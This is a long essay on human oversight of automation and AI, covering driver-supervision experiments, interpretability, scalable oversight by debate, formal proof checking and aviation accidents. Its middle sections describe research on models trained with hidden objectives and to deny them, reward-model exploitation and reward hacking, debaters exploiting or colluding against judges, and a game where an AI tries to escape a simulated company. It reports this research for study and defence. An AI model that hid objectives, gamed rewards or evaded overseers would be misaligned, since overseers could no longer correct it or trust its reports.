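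### Drivers who watched the obstacle and still hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and co-authors tested whether teaching people a machine's limits is enough for them to supervise it safely. On a test track, drivers supervised a car that steered itself and kept its distance from the vehicle ahead. After half an hour of almost flawless driving, the lead vehicle swerved, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about three seconds away. In two of the three experiments, the automated car would not brake or steer around the obstacle. Of the 76 drivers in those two experiments, 21 (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

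The drivers had been told to expect something like this. In the first experiment, they read two pages about the car's limitations and their duty to supervise, and 5 of 16 crashed. In the second, they had half an hour of classroom training, usually some days before the drive, and 16 of 60 still crashed. The training covered the fact that the car doesn't detect objects on the road, and a scenario in which the driver has to brake or steer around one.

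Warnings kept most drivers' eyes on the road, and half of the 60 drivers also got reminders to hold the steering wheel. Nine of the 30 who got these reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't. Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) appear to have examined the same drives more closely in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. They also found that requiring hands on the wheel made no difference, and that only drivers with high trust in the car crashed.

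In interviews, many of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. One had been about to steer away from the bag but thought the car would do it. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour.

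The result is alarming, but the 28 percent may not hold on real roads. All the drivers worked for Volvo Cars and had test staff in the vehicle with them, and some thought that hitting the target would probably not be dangerous. The comparison between written instructions and classroom training is also weak, because the two were tested in separate experiments with different warnings. Still, the drivers had been told about the relevant limit, and half an hour of good performance by the car seems to have outweighed what they were told. At the critical moment, they failed to predict that this car would not brake for this object.

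### Explanations for people who check a model's answers

Someone who checks a computer's recommendations often has time to study an explanation, unlike a driver, who has seconds to react. In a 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw the weight the model gave to each feature of an apartment, such as the number of bathrooms. Others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight.

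People who saw the workings of the two-feature model became better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the workings also made people worse at correcting large mistakes about odd apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, since people studying the weights may have paid less attention to the apartment itself.

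This experiment separates predicting a model's output, which requires knowledge of the model, from judging whether that output is right, which requires knowledge of apartments. A transparent display helped people predict the output but made it harder for them to judge it. Simple linear models are about as easy to explain as any model, so a poor explanation of a complicated system can't account for the failure.

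In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems, mostly to make decisions. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference.

People checking a system nevertheless ask for insight into it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn the system's strengths and weaknesses and look where it was likely to have awarded points wrongly. In workshops afterwards, they asked for more information about its capabilities and how it reached its decisions.

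That request is sensible, because a checker who knows where a system tends to fail can use the 15 seconds better. But the workshops recorded what people wanted, and did not compare how many errors they caught with and without that knowledge. The apartment-price experiment suggests that describing a system's weaknesses might help more than showing its reasoning, though neither study tested this directly.

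### How much researchers can see inside a language model

Interpretability researchers try to translate the numbers inside a large language model into terms people can understand. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into "features". Many of these correspond to recognisable things, such as a city or a tone of flattery.

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and co-authors at Anthropic published traces of how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model arrived at particular answers. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the Texas features in the trace were a real step in the calculation.

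The researchers also had the model add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done the addition, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. An overseer who relied on that explanation would therefore have been wrong about how the model adds, though not about what answers it gives.

The method produced a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Even these accounts captured only part of the computation, and a person needed hours to interpret the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words. In that form, the method could help specialists investigate a suspicious answer, but it was far too slow for supervising an AI agent at work and did not provide anything close to a model of the system.

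### Blind audits of models with hidden objectives

Partial access might still be enough to find a particular problem. Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by training a model to have a hidden objective. During ordinary training, programs called reward models score a language model's answers. The researchers taught their model to exploit flaws in these programs, even where users would not want it to. For example, it learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

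Four teams then examined the model without knowing what the objective was. Three had access to the model's internal numbers and training data, and all three found the objective. They used a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

The audit shows that people can uncover a hidden objective without anything like a complete account of the model, given enough access and some idea of where to look. It can't show whether looking inside the model made the difference, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit. The sample was also very small, with only four teams.

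Later audits have mostly used AI investigators, which can repeat the exercise many times. When Anthropic researchers gave an AI agent the same task later in 2025, it found the objective in 13 percent of its attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 percent.

*AuditBench*, which Abhay Sheshadri and co-authors published in 2026, comes closer to separating internal evidence from behaviour. It consists of 56 language models, each of which the researchers trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator examined the models with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that generated many varied prompts and collected the answers. The investigator got no better results with some tools that produced useful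 evidence by themselves, apparently because it did not use that evidence well.

These results favour studying a model's behaviour over its internal workings, at least with the tools of early 2026. They apply most directly to behaviour that some prompt can bring out. Overseers may still need evidence from the internal workings of a model that behaves normally until some later moment.

### Internal workings, behaviour, limits and context

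The experiments best support the value of knowing how a machine behaves, especially what it responds to and what it will do next. Kieras's students gained a great deal from knowing which control affected which part, and the pilots who forgot the automatic throttle lacked this kind of knowledge. Knowing a machine's internal workings helps when people can use them to infer its behaviour. Beyond that, the experiments provide little evidence that more detail improves oversight, and the apartment study found that it can do harm. These findings support the claim that an overseer needs some model of the system, but are evidence against the stronger claim that the model must be complete.

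Knowing a system's limits matters too, but the test-track drivers show that a person can learn a limit in a classroom and still fail to act on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree with Manheim and Homewood that intervening takes both understanding and control. The drivers had a working steering wheel and brakes, but most of those who crashed didn't recognise in time that they had to use them.

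Gaube and colleagues also distinguish taking over from a failed system from detecting errors in its output, and these jobs probably require different knowledge. Someone who takes over has to know what the machine is doing and when it will fail. Someone who looks for errors also has to know what a right answer would be, which depends on the task and its context. The claim that an overseer must understand the wider context has had the least direct testing. None of these experiments varied how much information overseers had about the surrounding situation.

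## Proofs and tests of a weaker judge checking a stronger system

An overseer who can't follow how a machine works may still be able to check its answers, because for some questions checking an answer takes far less ability than finding it. A person can factor 8,051 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime until one divides evenly, which happens on the 23rd try, with 83. Anyone told that the answer is 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference is much greater for large numbers. Between September 1993 and April 1994, about 600 people helped to factor a 129-digit number, but a computer can multiply the factors back together almost instantly. The multiplication is equally good evidence no matter who found the factors, so a person can accept them from a machine they neither understand nor trust.

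Researchers are trying to extend this advantage to harder questions through scalable oversight, which means methods for letting a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable AI system. A theorem from the 1950s limits how far they can extend the advantage.

### No checker works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what was predicted, making the prediction wrong. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any question about a program's behaviour that has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others.

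*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) points out that no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. Suppose one could. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm exactly when T stops, so the checker would also reveal whether T stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do for every program. The paper assumes that a superintelligence can run any program and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. It concludes that no procedure can block a superintelligence when it would do harm and allow it to run otherwise.

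This argument does not apply to a checker that sometimes blocks harmless programs. Such a checker could approve only the programs it can prove safe. Rice's theorem implies that it will block some safe programs, which may be acceptable. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions, with an error rate that is small but never zero. Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but this limit is little help in practice because checking every state of a real computer would require a much larger one.

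The most direct reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but people choose which programs to run. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. People could therefore deploy only AI systems designed to be checked. Even Yampolskiy, who argues partly from cybernetics that nobody can fully control advanced AI, accepts that people can completely verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

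Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and poverty, which require it to take in information about the state of the world. CSER answers that an AI system could surpass people at every ordinary task without running arbitrary programs. That seems logically right, but many AI agents now write and run their own code, which brings them closer to what the theorem assumes. A practical argument for relaxing the standard of proof is that people run billions of programs with no proof of safety and reasonably expect no disaster. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) observed this in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an earlier version of the paper, but doubted that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

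Most neural networks can be checked, at least in principle. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out that such a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each answer, so it always stops, and a checker could try every possible input. Since there are far too many inputs to try in practice, they suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable one with a safe default. The overseer then judges only what the system has just produced and doesn't have to predict everything it might do. But this requires a reliable test of what is acceptable, and Melo and colleagues regard finding one as the main difficulty.

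### How a weak verifier can question a strong prover

Some answers cannot be checked by a calculation as simple as multiplication. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power but may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

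A small example shows how questions can expose a lie. Suppose the prover has to add up 3x + xy + 2y over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 3 + 2 + 6 = 11, but the prover claims 12.

1. The verifier asks for the total over y as a formula in x. The true formula is 7x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. To defend its claim, the prover has to send a false formula whose values add up to 12, such as 8x + 2.
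2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The false formula gives 42, and the true one would give 37. The prover must now defend 42 as the total for x = 5.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in y with x fixed at 5. The true one is 7y + 15, but the prover needs values that add up to 42, so it sends 12y + 15.
4. The verifier picks y = 3. The prover's formula gives 51, but the original expression gives 15 + 15 + 6 = 36, so the verifier rejects the claim.

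Two different straight lines cross at one point at most, so the lie survives a round only if the verifier happens to pick that point, which is very unlikely when the verifier chooses from a large range of numbers. The method saves no work here, because there are only four combinations to add. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one calculation with the original expression.

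Adi Shamir used this technique to prove that every problem in a class called PSPACE has an interactive proof. A computer can solve these problems with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, but it may need an extremely long time. A verifier can therefore reach the right verdict on calculations it could never perform.

However, the verifier needs a precise expression for whatever it is checking, and nobody has one for whether a contract is fair or a summary is misleading. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that Shamir's result fails when the calculation consults a "black box", which is how the paper treats human judgement. It also shows that a weak verifier can still succeed if two provers compete.

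### Debate between two AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a competition in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks for separate counts below 50 and from 50 to 99. Alice gives 15 and 11. The first count is correct, so Bob challenges the second, and she has to split that range too. After about seven splits, Alice is defending a claim about one number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and that 91 is 7 × 13. For a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 splits.

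The theorem generalises this. Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q, given the statements made about it. If only Alice speaks, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), where some statement x, such as a factorisation, makes the judge rightly accept. If Bob can reply, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so Alice needs a statement x that makes the judge accept whatever reply y Bob gives. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, even though the judge can do only polynomial-time calculations.

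Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because people aren't algorithms and no real AI system plays perfectly. Debate also depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they leave for experiments to test.

Debate can also bring out context that the judge lacks. In another of their examples, a person choosing a holiday prefers Bali to Alaska until Alice points out that their passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that a faster passport service takes two weeks. The judge didn't have to know beforehand that passports would matter, but does need a reliable way to confirm how long the service takes. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. The passport example weakens the claim that an overseer must personally understand the wider context, but the overseer still depends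 on trustworthy evidence about it.

In the 2018 version, the honest side may need unlimited computing power. In the 2023 version, it can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if the dishonest side has no limit. A debater writes out a complete argument, and the judge checks a small part of it where the two sides disagree. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, so a person could help to assess a long contract by judging only a few sentences. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if the original kind of debate can settle a question, the judge needs to consult the transcript only O(log n) times, where n is the size of the question. Doubling the size of the question therefore adds only a fixed number of look-ups.

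Writing out the complete argument can take a lot of work, but splitting it up as Alice did can let a dishonest debater hide a false claim. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that each range contains none. One of these assertions must be false, but the honest debater can't identify which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has also appeared in experiments with people.

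*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice earns points by choosing a probability that is wrong and stating whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge it. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, neither side can tell which, and Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, it is off by at most 0.01. Alice therefore earns almost no points from an argument with a flaw that neither side can find.

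Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument by doubting every part of it slightly. The theorem therefore requires stability:

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim's answer is wrong, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the claim that most studies favour it has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. The method rejects correct arguments that are too fragile, which is safer than accepting incorrect ones.

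Making this work in training could be hard. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of splitting, which is only 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and five rounds. The bound on Bob's computing power also contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims at each step, which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. Three of the authors found an error in the original proof's definition of stability and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

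| Version | Debaters | Judge | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Both have unlimited computing power and play perfectly | Right about the final, simplest claim | In PSPACE |
| 2023 | The honest side needs only polynomial computing power, even against an unlimited opponent | Right about single steps, allowing for some randomness | Has a complete written argument that people could check, given enough time |
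| 2025 | The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover | Right about the simplest subclaims | Splits into subclaims that the prover can answer, without making the conclusion fragile |

All three versions assume that the AI systems try to win, that training finds the winning strategies, and that the systems don't cooperate against the judge. None assumes that the systems are honest. The judge needs sound judgement about small claims, but doesn't need a model of either debater. Experiments are needed to find out whether people or weaker AI models have that judgement.

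### Oversight across a gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system that chess players use, in which the chance of the overseer winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_adversary − E_overseer)/400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent therefore wins about one game in 11. The researchers gave each model two ratings in each game, one as an overseer and one as an adversary. They then fitted lines showing how these ratings changed with the model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots.

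They also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with a 90 percent chance each would all succeed only 73 percent of the time. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
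|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify the one hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but its estimated success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

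Oversight generally succeeded less often as the capability gap widened, but the reasons differed between tests. In Backdoor Code, stronger adversaries won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker adversaries. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues found this promising, though they warn that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge.

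The percentages come from fitted lines and from models that the researchers had told to play the adversary, so they are not forecasts. In Wargames, a third model narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped, so a win may reflect a good story more than a workable plan. The narrating model put the same fictional scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, into 12 percent of the games.

### Debate experiments of 2026

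People usually question a single AI model and then decide whether to accept its answer. Researchers call this consultancy and compare debate against it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors people made in an earlier consultancy experiment arose because the model obscured the relevant evidence.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that an independent critic can help a weaker judge check a stronger model. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model first agreed or disagreed with the answer; in consultancy, there was no second copy. The study tested five pairings of model and judge, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong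 answers. Debate raised the score over consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two.

Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges that improved, could solve only 12.5 percent of the puzzles itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model arguing before it, could solve 62.5 percent. The ability gap alone didn't determine whether debate helped. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to test the critic's objection, for instance by working through a counterexample. In the two pairings that did not improve, judges checked answers much less once a critic had commented, much as Skitka's students relied on prompts and neglected their gauges. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement, so one good critique may provide most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge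 that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Debate helped human judges in a study of claims they could not test themselves. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposing statements about ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between such statements before and after seeing the arguments. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

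Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single AI consultant, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Debate therefore helped people correct their mistakes, but their final accuracy was only 7.6 points above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several people rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant.

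Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that might be due to chance. Most other settings showed no gain like the one for people. Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help either. In panels of similar models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one.

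The two studies' results may differ because their judges could check different things. A judge can work through a counterexample to a program, but cannot confirm a claim about an unfamiliar technology during a short debate. Knowing less than the debaters is a smaller handicap when the judge can test the claim that decides the verdict.

Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues describe two such experiments from 2026. Wells and co-authors found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and co-authors found that debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) than ordinary training on an AI model's feedback.

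### Proof checkers as overseers

Persuasion has no effect on a computer proof checker. Mathematicians or AI systems write a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. It needs no information about who wrote the proof or how they found it, just as multiplying the factors confirms a factorisation regardless of who found them or how.

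In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026). If all the agents ran throughout, that is about 100 years of work by a single agent. Nobody could have followed all that work, but a computer checked the proof.

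A second case is the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that proves the answer is no. A formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), by Matemáticas y sus fronteras. These cases are strong evidence against the claim that an overseer needs a complete model of the system, since the checkers contained no model of the AI.

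A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people intended. Suppose someone formalising the invariant subspace problem left out "infinite-dimensional". A one-dimensional space has no subspaces except zero and itself, so any operator on it would be a counterexample. The checker would accept this trivial proof, and only a reader who understood the problem would notice the mistake. The wording also matters in the Navier–Stokes results. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026) describes a heavily AI-assisted proof, released in November by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, that speeds can become infinite without any outside force. A checker can accept both proofs, but someone has to read the statements to see that they establish different things.

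Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof, so the person's job stays manageable. But the check covers only the proof. If one of the 10,000 agents had copied private files or attacked another computer during those 88 hours, the proof would still have passed. Overseeing an agent's conduct requires other safeguards, such as limits on which actions it can take.

Most work has no formal statement to check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Part of the gap probably exists because developers can use reliable automatic checks to mark huge numbers of practice answers. If so, AI may surpass people soonest where its answers are easiest to check, which is somewhat reassuring. But people also use the same models for open-ended work,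 where they may have no good check even if the model is less capable. A reviewer of AI-written code can test whether a program meets its specification, but whether it is what the customer needed depends on facts about the customer. Two AI debaters could draw attention to those facts, but the reviewer would still need a trustworthy way to confirm them.

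## Accident investigations and safety records

Unlike someone checking a finished proof, a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected may have less than a minute to work out what is happening. Accident reports describe such moments in unusual detail because flight recorders preserve what the aircraft did, which controls the pilots moved and what they said. Investigators still have to infer most of what the pilots believed.

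### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when its autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest about eight minutes earlier. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, reconstructed the sequence in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), after searchers had recovered the recorders from the seabed.

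Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes on the nose that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. When the computers detected that the measured speeds differed, the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. The flight controls also changed from "normal law", in which the computers keep the aircraft from stalling, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. No message on the display made it clear that the speeds differed.

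A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. On this flight the co-pilot at the controls raised it, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed. The other co-pilot correctly said "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds after the disconnection, but neither of them called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The left-hand speed display had been working again for about 15 seconds when the stall warning began to sound continuously. The warning lasted 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it.

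The logic of the stall warning made things worse. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the warning. The aircraft became so slow that the warning stopped while the stall was at its deepest. When the pilot finally lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to trigger it.

The crew may have thought they were flying too fast. The pilot flying said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. His training had linked heavy vibration to overspeed as well as to stalls, although on an A330 it occurs only near a stall. The flight director, which shows pilots where to point the nose, was also indicating a slight climb. The BEA offers this as a likely explanation, since the pilot never said what he thought the problem was.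 The captain returned after about a minute and a half, when the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute, and did not identify the stall either.

The BEA thought that understanding flight at high altitude, where a steep climb quickly uses up speed, could have helped the crew considerably. The pilots hardly needed to know more about the computers. Air France's manual covered high-altitude flight in 38 pages, but neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, or the unreliable-airspeed procedure there. That procedure is to set a suitable nose angle and thrust, and it works whether or not the pilot knows why the airspeed readings were lost. It requires little knowledge, but the pilots had to be able to apply it within seconds.

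### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco, killing three passengers. The weather was clear and the automation had no fault. The accident is a clearer case of a crew misunderstanding a machine. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the loss of automatic speed control to the pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic", almost the same language used in research on mental models.

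The aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. That mode flies towards a selected altitude, which was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This overrode the autothrottle, the system that adjusts engine power, and it switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The airline said the crew reasonably believed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land (WGBH, 2014).

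At 500 feet the aircraft was at the correct speed, 137 knots, but it was slowing and the engines were still idling. At about 200 feet the crew noticed that they were low and slow, but they only began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

Combéfis's analysis of the 777's flight director alone found that a pilot could have full control of it without knowing whether it was on. On this flight, whether it was on mattered a great deal because the flight director interacted with the autothrottle. The autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots if both of the flight director's switches had been off at the same moment. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning both off and then one back on, but this crew's switches were never both off together.

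But the crew could have landed safely without understanding any of this. The airspeed was on the display throughout, and anyone who saw it falling could have solved the problem by pushing the levers forward. The false belief was dangerous mainly because it gave the pilots a reason not to check the airspeed. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. NTSB investigator William Bramble told the Flight Safety Foundation that the official cause lists four failings by the crew and implies a fifth, that nobody detected the pilot's mistake.

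The investigators also named the complexity of the automation and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors, and recommended both a simpler design and better training. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to Asiana, the NTSB asked for more manual flying, because the airline's policy had been to use automation as fully as possible. The board thought a pilot with more practice flying by hand would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power.

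### The Boeing 737 MAX

Most pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know that their aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. MCAS played a central part in the crashes of Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS operated. It was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it moved the stabilizer when a single sensor showed too high an angle of attack. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five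 seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

On Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew countered nearly every push until the last few. The same faulty sensor had also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

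Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted stabilizer movement, counter it at once and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes turning off two cutout switches. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer without the other alerts, which left out the confusion that would accompany a real sensor failure. Indonesian investigators found that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect, The Jakarta Post (2019) reported. Boeing also had evidence against these assumptions from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that the condition could be catastrophic, according to Fortune (2020).

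The most informative flight was the aircraft's previous one, a day before the crash, when a different crew faced the same fault. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised that the stabilizer was moving by itself and told the others how to stop it. The captain turned the cutout switches off, then on again to see what would happen. The problem came back almost immediately, so he turned them off again, and the crew flew on to Jakarta adjusting the stabilizer by hand.

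That crew controlled a function that they almost certainly did not know existed. They needed to know only that the stabilizer was moving when it should not, and that two switches would disconnect its motor. Like an autopilot's disconnect button, the switches work for many faults. This is strong evidence against the claim that an overseer needs a complete model. However, the crew relied on an extra pilot, who had no other duties, to notice the problem.

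The captain then reported the alerts but not his use of the cutout switches. The crew of flight 610 took over the aircraft without knowing he had used them, which would have helped them.

The Ethiopian crew had more information than the crew in the first accident, but they still crashed. After the first accident, the FAA had added the symptoms to the flight manual, with an instruction to turn the cutout switches off and leave them off. The recorder data suggest that the crew did turn them off. But MCAS had already left the aircraft badly out of balance, and the pilots had to keep pulling hard to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the switches were apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing which switch stops the system is therefore not enough if the pilot uses it late and cannot undo what the system has already done.

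### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on an Airbus A380 burst as the plane climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. Debris damaged the aircraft's structure and many of its systems, but the crew returned to Singapore and landed safely, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013).

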